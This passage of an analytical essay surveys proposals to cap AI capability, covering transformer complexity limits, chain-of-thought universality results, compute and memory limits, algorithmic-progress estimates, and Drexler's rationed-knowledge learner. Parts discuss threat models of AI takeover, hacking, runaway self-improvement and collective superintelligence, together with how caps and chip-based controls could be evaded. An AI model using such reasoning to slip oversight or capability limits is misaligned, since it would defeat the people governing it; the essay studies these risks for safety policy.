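A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. A learner with a short program will therefore fail to learn some sequence only slightly more complex than itself, even if it runs on an infinitely fast computer.

This theorem is of limited use as a cap. Legg also proved that very simple predictors can learn some sequences vastly more complex than themselves. A predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually be right about a sequence that starts with a billion random digits and then continues with zeros. A slightly cleverer one can learn any sequence that repeats a string, however long and random the string is. The theorem guarantees that every short program fails to learn some sequence, but the proof provides only a sequence constructed to contradict that program, and there is no reason to expect the chemistry of explosives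 to resemble it.

A short learner can also become a complex predictor by absorbing complex data. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the weights it produces, because most of the weights' content comes from the training text. Limiting the length of the training code would therefore do little to limit the model. Designers also cannot rely on mathematics to separate strong predictors from weak ones. Legg found that beyond a moderate level of complexity, the analysis runs into Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved.

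### Programs that ran out of steam

For most of the history of AI, programs stopped improving long before anyone needed to cap them. Self-improvement was one of seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. Two years later John McCarthy, one of the organizers, proposed a program called the Advice Taker. It inspired much work on logic and planning but never learned in the general way he had in mind. According to Hall, the later systems that learned from experience could do so only within an area their designers had set in advance, while the general ones "learned" only when somebody programmed them.

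This record led many researchers to dismiss the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". Their favorite examples were Lenat's AM and Eurisko. Hall finds this ironic, because those two programs came closest to the kind of learning people wanted.

AM and Eurisko stalled because their hypothesis class was hard to search, not because it was too small, as the perceptron's was. A program that writes new pieces of program can in principle express almost anything, but each new concept can combine with all the earlier ones. A program with 10 concepts has 45 pairs to consider, and one with 1,000 has 499,500. The more such a program had built, the more candidates it had to examine to find the next good one. In Hall's view, genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, had the same ceiling.

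Hall still thought unlimited learning was possible, partly because of evolution. Evolution also searches and builds on what it has found, so by the same logic it should have stopped at single-celled life. Since it didn't, he inferred that some technique must keep the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to copy it. But evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms, so its success may not be much evidence of what a particular machine could do.

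A limit that comes from a difficult search is a poor basis for a cap. Nobody designed the ceiling that AM and Eurisko hit or proved that it existed, and it could disappear as soon as somebody found a better way to guess which candidates to try.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer's designers choose its number of layers, which stays the same however long the input is. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so a longer text means more work in each layer but no more layers.

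*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers to circuits. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes some 0s and 1s and outputs a single 0 or 1. Its depth is the longest chain of gates between an input and the output. A threshold gate counts the 1s among its inputs and compares the count with a fixed number, much like a perceptron with equal weights. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with the same depth for inputs of every length, and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. The paper's theorem uses a version of TC⁰ that also requires that a simple program can write out the circuit for each length.

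Merrill and Sabharwal proved that anything a transformer can compute in one pass is in TC⁰. They assumed that the precision of its internal numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to point to any position in the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) later extended the result to precision far beyond what anyone could use in practice.

It has been proved that a single pass stays inside TC⁰, a class large enough to include sorting a list and long multiplication. TC⁰ probably doesn't include solving systems of linear equations, checking whether an arbitrary grammar could produce a given sentence, or general planning problems. Linear equations are among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as some power of the input length. If TC⁰ circuits could solve them, they could solve everything in P.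 Hardly any complexity theorist believes that, but nobody has ruled it out, so it is still a conjecture that linear equations are outside TC⁰.

The result has other limitations as a cap. It concerns exact solutions for inputs that are "large enough", and nobody has worked out how large that is for a particular model. A transformer might solve every system of ten equations in one pass and fail only on systems larger than any user would enter. A harmful request may also be short, and the model may only need to recall the answer.

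Merrill and Sabharwal trace this limit, which nobody chose for safety, to the parallel design that lets developers train transformers quickly on many chips. They speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar weakness. They also wonder whether the weakness might help learning by narrowing the hypothesis space, but they had no evidence for this.

### Writing the steps down

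The theorem about a single pass doesn't cover a model that reads its own output, as language models do with every new token. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before it answers.

Suppose a transformer is given a long list of instructions for rearranging five bottles. If it has to name the final order at once, it must combine all the instructions within its fixed number of layers. If it can write down the order after each instruction, each pass only has to handle one rearrangement. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers can solve this problem if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, although most experts conjecture that the problem is outside TC⁰.

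How much a chain adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of *n* tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more, and still only what a computer could do with a very small memory |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, such as following the bottles, and possibly more |
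| Up to some power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

The larger abilities come from a construction in which each written token simulates one step of a Turing machine. The construction uses a slightly modified transformer and an idealized form of attention, the mechanism that gives a transformer access to earlier tokens. The results show that suitable weights exist, but ordinary training might never produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal also think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps probably takes too much computation to be practical.

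More recent experiments suggest that trained models do much of this work in their chains. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan et al., 2026) defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. A transformer that runs only a fixed number of times is a shallow circuit, so no training can lift it above the ceiling. One of the paper's tasks resembles the bottles, with 60 possible final orders, and the researchers take its ceiling to be 1 in 60, the accuracy of guessing. Small transformers that learned to write out the running order solved the task at every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased the chain before the final answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models without a chain did well on short lists, and adding layers let them handle longer ones, but their accuracy also collapsed when the lists got long enough.

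The same team erased the chains of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy, measured from 0 to 1, fell by 0.52 to 0.82. Shuffling the sentences of a chain didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. Nobody knows the ceilings of these problems, so the experiment doesn't establish how well a model could do without a chain. These models had learned to rely on one, and a model trained to answer immediately might do better.

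A company could therefore cap a transformer by allowing it only one pass, or a small fixed number of passes, per question. The cap would hold regardless of the training data, but it would restrict useful mathematics along with everything else. It would also depend entirely on the software around the network. Anyone with a copy of the weights could restore the loop that feeds tokens back into the network, which takes only a few lines of code.

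### Models that can run any program

Even with a chain of thought, a language model can read only as much text as fits in its context window. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) explains that this makes the model by itself equivalent to a machine with a finite number of states, and that no such machine can run some algorithms. The paper then shows that adding an external memory removes this limit.

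In Schuurmans's design, the language model serves as the processor of a computer. A simple program fetches a prompt from memory and gives it to the model. It then searches the reply for instructions such as "store 1 in location 42", carries them out, and fetches the next prompt. Schuurmans limited this program to basic text matching so that it couldn't do the real computing. He used Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and did not change its weights.

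Schuurmans had the system imitate a universal Turing machine with just 15 internal states and two symbols, so the model had to respond correctly to only 29 prompts. He tried them all. The software always took the model's top-scoring token, so a prompt that worked once would work every time. With enough memory, the system could therefore run any program.

A year later, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, did without the separate memory. They found a single prompt with which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of another universal system. Their method needs an unusual form of decoding, in which the model reads from the front of a very long string and the software adds each reply to the end, so the string serves as the memory.

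Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, got a version with 1,857 rules to work with a Llama 4 model. They then did the same with untrained models, whose weights were random. They trained separate networks to translate the symbols of the rules into inputs for the random model and to translate its outputs back. This worked for several architectures, as long as the model was above a certain size. They concluded that training makes a model easier to program, because people can then ask for a computation in ordinary language, but doesn't give it the power to compute.

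*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that a single finite transformer can compute every computable function, given the right prompt for each. In theory, then, the form of a language model with enough room for notes does not limit what it can compute.

We can learn little about danger from this, as the random models show. A network with random weights can't answer a question about solvents, let alone explosives. Somebody would have to supply the program first, as with Deutsch's universal hardware, whereas a cap is meant to limit what the system can produce after a brief request or after reading a textbook.

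Models also fall far short of reliably doing what the proofs show is possible. Schuurmans reported that his system was brittle. Some language models failed the test, short and ugly prompts worked better than clear ones, and he never got the model to handle "if … then … else" dependably. Length is another obstacle. According to *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025), one earlier construction must write tokens at least in proportion to the machine's memory for every step it simulates. A program that ran for a million steps with a million memory cells would need roughly a trillion tokens.

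Over long computations, small errors add up. A model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time has about a 37 percent chance of completing a thousand steps without a mistake. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025) tested 20 language models on working through simple programs step by step, and all became less accurate as the number of steps grew. In *BeyondBench* (2025), models that solved 80 to 90 percent of 4×4 Sudoku puzzles solved fewer than 10 percent of 9×9 ones. Most open models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed with six, which takes at least 63 moves. GPT-5 scored about 72 percent on the benchmark's hardest set of problems. Newer models may well complete more steps before making a mistake.

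This kind of unreliability doesn't cap a model's capabilities, because a tool can make up for it. A model that can write and run the few lines of code needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks doesn't have to make the moves itself. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) argue more generally that a bounded model becomes universal when engineers connect it to a computing device, and that agents that are provably safe separately can still be unsafe together.

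### An architecture meant to be a dead end

If the form of ordinary language models doesn't usefully limit their capabilities, researchers could look for an architecture that does. An online essay from around the end of 2024, *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance*, proposes a "tuned dead end", a kind of AI that is useful below human level but can't exceed it. Governments would require developers to use this design for any general AI above a certain size. The author expects limits on computing power to become unenforceable once small, cheap devices can run human-level AI, and wants a replacement for them.

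The name comes from a thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers letters in Chinese by looking up suitable replies. In the essay's version, the room has a library of every possible conversation. Such a library couldn't exist, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. The author wants to deliberately build this kind of growth into an AI system, so that each gain in intelligence requires far more resources than the one before.

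The architecture would have to resist gradual improvement, so that developers could not get past its limit by tinkering and would have to start from scratch to do better. The author prefers this to a limiter in the code, which people can remove. The architecture would also have to be worth using. Below its ceiling, it should perform as well as deep learning with less computing power, so that companies would want to switch once they expected the government to stop them from scaling up anyway.

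To make the dead end competitive, the author distinguishes two directions of growth. The system should scale "horizontally", meaning that a bigger version can learn any number of additional facts and specific skills, but not "vertically", by getting better at putting the pieces together by itself. In the terms used here, its knowledge could grow without limit but its learning ability couldn't.

That is the reverse of what the company did when it filtered the chemistry assistant's data. A chemistry assistant built on this plan could store every published procedure, including those for explosives, and would have trouble only with inventing new ones. This might suit someone who mainly fears a machine that outwits its makers, but it does nothing about recipes that already exist. It may also be hard to separate storing skills from inventing new ones. The person in the Chinese room gives perfect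 replies without reasoning about the conversation. With enough stored skills, a system might do much of what people had hoped to prevent, so the cap would depend on how fast the store has to grow.

The evidence that a suitable architecture exists is indirect. The author points out that many statistical methods use their data well but search for only a limited range of patterns, and that only deep learning has scaled to today's most capable systems. Neural networks are often not the best tool for ordinary data analysis. The author suggests a first experiment of building a language model out of decision trees, which classify things by a series of simple questions, and measuring how much worse it is than a transformer of the same size. The author expects the decision-tree model to be too poor to teach us much.

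I doubt that a record of failure is enough to meet the requirement about gradual improvement. The single-layer perceptron was also a dead end until engineers added layers. AM and Eurisko stalled, but nobody proved that their successors had to. A regulator would need a proof that covers small changes to the architecture and anything people might attach to it. The essay considers one easy option, allowing only plain language models and banning systems that add search or long reasoning. But it then cites *Ask, and it shall be given* as a sign that plain language models may not be a dead end.

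Enforcement could also fail. Inspectors would have to recognize the permitted architecture from outside, perhaps from how a program uses memory and processors, without reading everybody's data. To test whether this is possible, the author proposes a contest in which one team writes a program to detect which algorithm a chip is running and another team tries to fool it. Developers might also run forbidden networks on ordinary processors and accept the loss of speed. The author hopes this would be too inefficient to be worth it, at least for some decades.

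In a comment added a few months later, the author gave up on the main route to making a dead end competitive, which was to beat deep learning by getting more out of the same data. The author now thought that language model pre-training was probably already quite data-efficient. Without that advantage, companies would have little reason to switch voluntarily, and governments would have to force them to use a weaker technology.

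## Limits on computing power, memory and speed

A limit on computing power is easier to write into a rule than a limit on architecture, because inspectors can count the operations a chip performs even though they may not be able to tell which architecture it is running. They also don't need to understand the inside of a network to enforce the limit. The most important quantity is a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Limiting training compute caps a model's ability only if that ability depends closely on the amount of compute used.

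### How computing power limits ability

Developers track a language model's progress by its loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources that go into training. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of how training methods have improved, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

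*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers estimate the other numbers from experiments. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added because the network is finite, and the third is the loss added because the text is finite.

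Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights, *N*, times the amount of training text, *D*. Under a fixed compute limit, developers who want a bigger network must train it on less text, and even the best balance between the two cannot bring the loss below a certain level. Further reductions in loss also take increasingly large amounts of compute. If the exponents on *N* and *D* were both one third, halving the loss penalties for limited network size and limited text would take 8 times as many weights and 8 times as much text, and so 64 times the compute.

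A low loss is not the same thing as ability at useful tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They assumed that within a family of models with the same training method, capability *C* rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute *F*:

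*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Their average value for *k* was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This average comes from only three families of Llama models, with four models in each. *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* never changed, a limit on *F* would cap *C*.

Running speed limits how much an AI system can compute in an hour. A network that uses all its weights for every token performs about two operations per weight, so one with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token. On hardware that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it can produce at most 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 million an hour. But if its owners can wait, a machine running at half the speed will reach the same answer in twice the time. Memory is a stricter limit, because a program that needs more memory than the machine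 has will fail however long it runs.

### Artificial stupidity

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed using all three limits to hold a general AI at or below the level of an average person. They took the term "artificial stupidity" from chatbots and video games. Chatbot programmers add typing errors to make the bots seem human, and game designers often make an enemy miss its first shot so that the player has time to react.

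They began by estimating the limits of the brain. If each synapse stores one bit, the brain holds at most about 10¹⁵ bits. Bostrom had estimated that it performs at most 10¹⁷ operations per second, and psychologists have found that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. Trazzi and Yampolskiy then recommended hardware that falls short of these figures:

- For storage, they suggested about 10⁷ bits, which Turing had considered a practicable size for a machine that could pass as human in conversation. They considered anything over about 10 gigabytes unsafe, because the machine could then keep a copy of Wikipedia.
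- The working memory would hold only two or three pointers to items in long-term storage, and writing to long-term storage would be slow.
- The machine would pause before responding to a complex image, which takes a person up to a tenth of a second to process. It would also take longer over a decision the more information the choice involved, as people do.

They did not recommend slowing the processor's clock to the speed of the brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and an ordinary processor's clock ticks two billion times, but the brain does far more in parallel. A conventional computer with a brain's clock speed would probably be too slow to hold a conversation.

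Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognized that limiting operations per second would not be enough. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks and may not have found the best algorithms, so a machine could perform fewer operations per second than a person and still think better. Bostrom had distinguished a machine that thinks like a person but much faster from one that thinks much better, and slow hardware rules out only the first kind.

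They proposed limiting quality by building 14 human cognitive biases into the machine. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long tasks will take, would stop it from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness, the tendency to see only an object's usual use, would stop it from hacking. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching and behave accordingly. They admitted that some of these biases could make the machine irrational and advised designers to add them with caution.

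The 14 biases are the weakest part of the proposal. People have all of them, yet some people have planned successful coups. Several of the biases also have little to do with ability. Status quo bias, for example, would make the machine prefer to leave things as they are, so it belongs under what Bostrom calls motivation selection rather than capping.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy listed four problems themselves:

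- Their design assumes that the first general AI will be a set of neural networks that imitate the parts of the brain, and it may not suit any other kind.
- Preventing the machine from improving its own hardware or software may be very difficult. It may even conflict with corrigibility, which means letting people correct the machine.
- A machine under such heavy constraints may not be able to have general intelligence at all.
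- Nobody could extend the design to make a safe superintelligence.

The history of language models bears on the third problem. At 16 bits per weight, 10⁷ bits would hold 625,000 weights, and nobody has come close to general intelligence with a network that small. Ten gigabytes would hold five billion weights, and the open reasoning models that He and colleagues tested on competition mathematics start at 1.5 billion. The suggested limit of 10⁷ bits is therefore much too low for a useful language model, while ten gigabytes, the figure considered unsafe, leaves room for a rather capable one. A designer would have to find the right limit between the two by experiment, and repeat the search whenever somebody learned to do more with fewer weights.

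### Two limits for every developer

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes much higher limits, which governments would impose on everybody. His starting figures are 10²⁷ FLOP for the total computation behind any output of an AI system and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running the system. The first figure was more than any developer had used when he wrote. By his rough conversion, the second equals about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

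The limit on total compute is meant to stop AI from becoming too powerful, and the limit on the rate is meant to stop it from operating too quickly. Together they should prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Aguirre doesn't expect them to prevent an AI that is powerful enough to disrupt society, unless governments set them quite low. For systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, he relies on strict legal liability and licensing. He also recognizes that compute is only a rough guide to ability, and ability only a rough guide to risk. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4, so a narrow but dangerous system could stay far below the limit on total compute.

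The rate limit is generous by Trazzi and Yampolskiy's standards, since it is a thousand times Bostrom's upper estimate for one brain.

Aguirre's rules for counting computation close some loopholes. An output's total includes every computation that could have affected it, such as preparing the data, fine-tuning, and running any other AI that supplied training material. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on a larger model's outputs. The small model's total then includes the computation used to train the larger one. But if a company trains several models and people discard most of them, the computation used to train the discarded ones doesn't count toward the total for the model it keeps.

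Enforcement would rely on chips because few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them. Chipmakers could add security features like those that lock a stolen phone. A chip might connect only to other chips on an approved list, or run only as long as somebody keeps renewing its license.

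In Aguirre's example, the United States first asks companies to pause any training run that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, companies must register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second needs regular permission from a remote "governor". The countries that make advanced chips then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the one that oversees nuclear energy. The agency could raise the limit if someone proved that a more powerful system was safe, or lower it as algorithms improved.

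### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

The agency would need the power to lower the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *F* allows the same ability that a limit of *F* × *g*ᵗ would have allowed at the start. To hold ability constant, the agency would have to lower the limit to *F*/*g*ᵗ.

If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 over five years. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would then allow what takes 2.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP today, and the limit would have to be cut to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to hold ability constant. Aguirre cites a finding that image recognition has needed 2.5 times less computation each year, and concedes that a limit on computation won't be useful for very long if the most capable systems improve as fast.

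The rate of algorithmic progress in language models is very uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that pre-training efficiency improved by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares this with two other estimates, and all three imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. But studies of newer models have produced higher rates. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated a factor of about 6 a year, with results from 1 to 50 depending on which models they used to estimate *k*. A newer essay, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, offers a guess of 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long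 warned about advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured factors of 16 to 60 a year and gives an overall estimate of 20, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

Five years at each of these rates would do the following to a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP:

| Gain per year | Where the rate comes from | What the limit would allow, in today's FLOP | Limit that would hold ability constant |
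|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end of the ranges from Epoch AI and MIRI | 3.2 × 10²⁸ | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.4 × 10²⁹ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues | 7.8 × 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | Epoch AI's best guess | 10³² | 10²² |
| 20 times | MIRI's expectation | 3.2 × 10³³ | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |

Nobody knows whether any of these rates will last five years. If progress continued at 10 times a year for that long, a cluster running at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second could, in theory, perform the necessary 10²² FLOP in under three hours. Aguirre estimates that about 100 of the newest chips, costing about 5 million dollars in total, can run at that speed. Inspectors would then have to watch thousands of organizations instead of a handful.

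These rates don't all measure the same thing. MIRI measured what it calls catch-up progress, or how quickly developers learn to reproduce an existing ability with less compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked how the least compute any model had used to reach each score on an index of ten benchmarks fell over time. The results ranged from 2× a year at one score to about 30,000× at another. Critics replied that this spread shows the method is unreliable, and that newer models may do well partly because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure because it requires estimating how much more a developer could achieve with the same compute if nobody had reached that level before.

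Catch-up can go faster because a small model can learn from a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance using about 3 percent of the training compute. But Epoch AI explains that distillation can't raise what a given amount of compute achieves if nobody has trained a model with more, because there is no better model to learn from.

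If everybody obeys the limit, the middle rows of the table are probably a better guide than the last row to how far ability would rise. The last row matters more if an agency tries to lower the limit, because developers could then distill existing models, trained under the old limit, with little compute. Aguirre's rules would count the teacher's compute, but only if inspectors could find out which teacher a developer had used.

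The usual measurements of gains from new methods may also be too low. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. They point out that this figure leaves out the progress that first made the ability possible. With much older methods, the same result might have taken an astronomical amount of compute. A cap is supposed to stop abilities that no system has yet, and for those the gain from a new method could be far larger than 3- or 6-fold a year.

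Ho and colleagues also estimated how fast frontier models would improve if training compute stopped growing. Frontier models have gained about 0.55 points a year on the researchers' scale, and better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3. The researchers found that these points correspond fairly well to the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. By their formula, a gain of 0.55 points multiplies that length by 7.6 and a gain of 0.3 multiplies it by 3, so a fixed limit on training compute would slow progress a good deal but wouldn't stop it.

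### Whether a limit also slows the algorithms

That estimate assumes that algorithms would improve at the same rate whatever the limit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the rate might depend on the limit, because the most valuable algorithms show their benefits only at large scale.

They trained small transformers and compared them with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical large model of 2023, and concluded that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 when they learned to divide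 compute evenly between bigger networks and more text. The other improvements they counted gave a combined factor of 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, and the first two improvements account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements together gave a gain of about 20-fold.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses two formulas to show when a fixed limit on training compute would cap capability. Let *A* be the quality of the available algorithms and *T* the training compute. If capability equals *A* × *T*, better algorithms keep raising it without limit, even when *T* is fixed. If it equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two, fixing *T* caps capability. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising *A* further to 1,000 adds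 nothing because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms.

The evidence that we live in such a world is thin. Epoch AI notes that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues report in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that they found hardly any sign in their own data that new algorithms change how steeply performance rises with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* accepts Gundlach and colleagues' finding but suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large scales because compute was growing. If governments stopped that growth, researchers would presumably look for algorithms that do more at the permitted scale.

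Even if the finding is right, it supports a low limit more than a high one. By Gundlach and colleagues' figures, eleven years of progress would have eroded a limit of 10¹⁶ FLOP by a factor of about 20, and a limit of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP by a factor of about 3,360. Aguirre's limit is almost 100,000 times higher than the larger of these, so developers who obeyed it could still use every algorithm that helps at today's scales.

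Gundlach and colleagues add that limits on compute would make good algorithms harder to discover as well as harder to use. Researchers need large experiments to find out which ideas work at large scale. An idea that will matter at that scale may look unimpressive in a small test, and Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

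Aguirre's limit would still allow companies to run most of those experiments. It applies to each output rather than to a company's total computing, so a company could run as many trials below 10²⁷ FLOP as it could afford. It would only be unable to test what works above the limit, where it couldn't legally use the results anyway. A limit on a company's total computing power would slow research much more, but it would also restrict how many customers the company could serve.

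Much of the progress in AI may not depend on algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent gain comes from better training data, much of it generated by other models, and notes that capabilities have improved over the last year without much growth in training compute. Better data might also help more at large scale, but nobody has tested this properly.

### Longer thinking and more copies

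Developers can also raise a model's ability after they have used all their training compute, by letting it write a long chain of thought before it answers, as reasoning models do. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though these models cost substantially more to run. By that estimate, a reasoning model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would perform like a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP that answers at once.

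MIRI's comparison of two Chinese models illustrates the trade-off between training compute and the cost of use. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens per answer. A regulator who looked only at training would have recorded the newer model as a much smaller system than the older one.

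For many dangerous tasks, the extra running cost would be no obstacle. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* mentions an experiment in which language models produced working cyberattacks for about 24 dollars each. Even if the cost were ten times higher, an attacker could probably still pay it.

Aguirre's limit on running speed is meant to address this problem, and his limit on total computation also counts what a model uses while it answers. Both limits still allow a lot of computation per answer. If a developer used half of the 10²⁷ FLOP total on training, the model could work on a single question at the maximum rate of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for 58 days before it reached the total limit.

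The same computing power could instead run many copies of a model at once. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so a system running at the maximum rate could produce 50 million tokens a second. That could support a million copies, each writing 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than most people can read. Real hardware would run fewer copies, but still a very large number.

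Copies help most when somebody can check the answers. Suppose a chemistry assistant finds a workable way to make a new solvent in 1 attempt out of 100, and a laboratory can test each proposal. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 copies succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Together, the copies can reliably do a task that each one usually fails, even though the assistant hasn't learned anything. When nobody can recognize a good answer, extra attempts help much less, although copies can still divide a large job among themselves.

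Bostrom calls the extreme case collective superintelligence, in which a large number of lesser minds together far outperform any existing mind. Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote his definition, but their limits apply to each machine separately. A thousand machines could all stay below human level and still work together on a problem that no person could solve.

Aguirre's rate limit covers connected networks, so a company couldn't avoid it by splitting one system into a thousand linked parts. But his count of the computation behind an output stops wherever a person has significantly changed the input. If each person on a team ran a separate system and rewrote the messages that passed between the systems, the count would start again with every message.

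## Withholding information from the learner

Limiting computing power holds a model back in every subject. Designers who worry about a single subject can instead restrict what the model learns from, as the company did when it removed texts about explosives from the chemistry assistant's training data. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed going much further with superhuman systems by preserving their full ability to learn, removing nearly all their knowledge, and then rationing what they could learn.

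### Drexler's empty learner

Drexler was planning for a time when AI systems can design better AI systems, nobody understands how they work inside, and people are bound to use them anyway because they are so useful. He proposed that developers ask such a system for a shorter program, rather than a more intelligent one as they normally would, on the condition that the shorter program can still pass a wide range of tests after lessons in the relevant subjects. The "MDL" in his title stands for minimum description length.

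The lessons supply the facts, so a program that already contains those facts is longer than it needs to be. The rewriting should therefore remove knowledge and leave the ability to learn. Drexler calls this distillation, but it differs from the kind in which a small model is trained on a large model's outputs.

Suppose that a company wants such a system to design solvents. It would take four steps, the last of them optional:

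1. Distill a strong system into a compact learner with almost no content.
2. Control its lessons, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. The learner first gets general practice in learning, then a narrow course on solvents that the company has audited.
3. Save a copy of the tutored system, called a checkpoint, and start every job from that copy. Whatever a customer's request reveals about the outside world then disappears when the job ends.
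4. Distill the system again, keeping only what it needs for solvents. This can remove its ability to learn and leave a non-learning system.

The scheme works best for contingent knowledge, meaning facts that could have been otherwise and so can't be deduced from general principles. Vocabulary is Drexler's main example. Babies can learn any language without starting with a word of it. No system, however intelligent, could guess a dictionary, because it couldn't know whether the dictionary should be English, Chinese or Klingon. He puts most of biology in the same category, along with the parts of chemistry that depend on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. A distilled learner would presumably keep only subjects such as mathematics, logic and statistics.

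Once the lessons begin, it is harder to tell what information the system has, because it can draw inferences from them. Drexler thought designers could sometimes set clear bounds on these inferences, but that doing so might be extremely hard when the system learns from samples of everyday knowledge.

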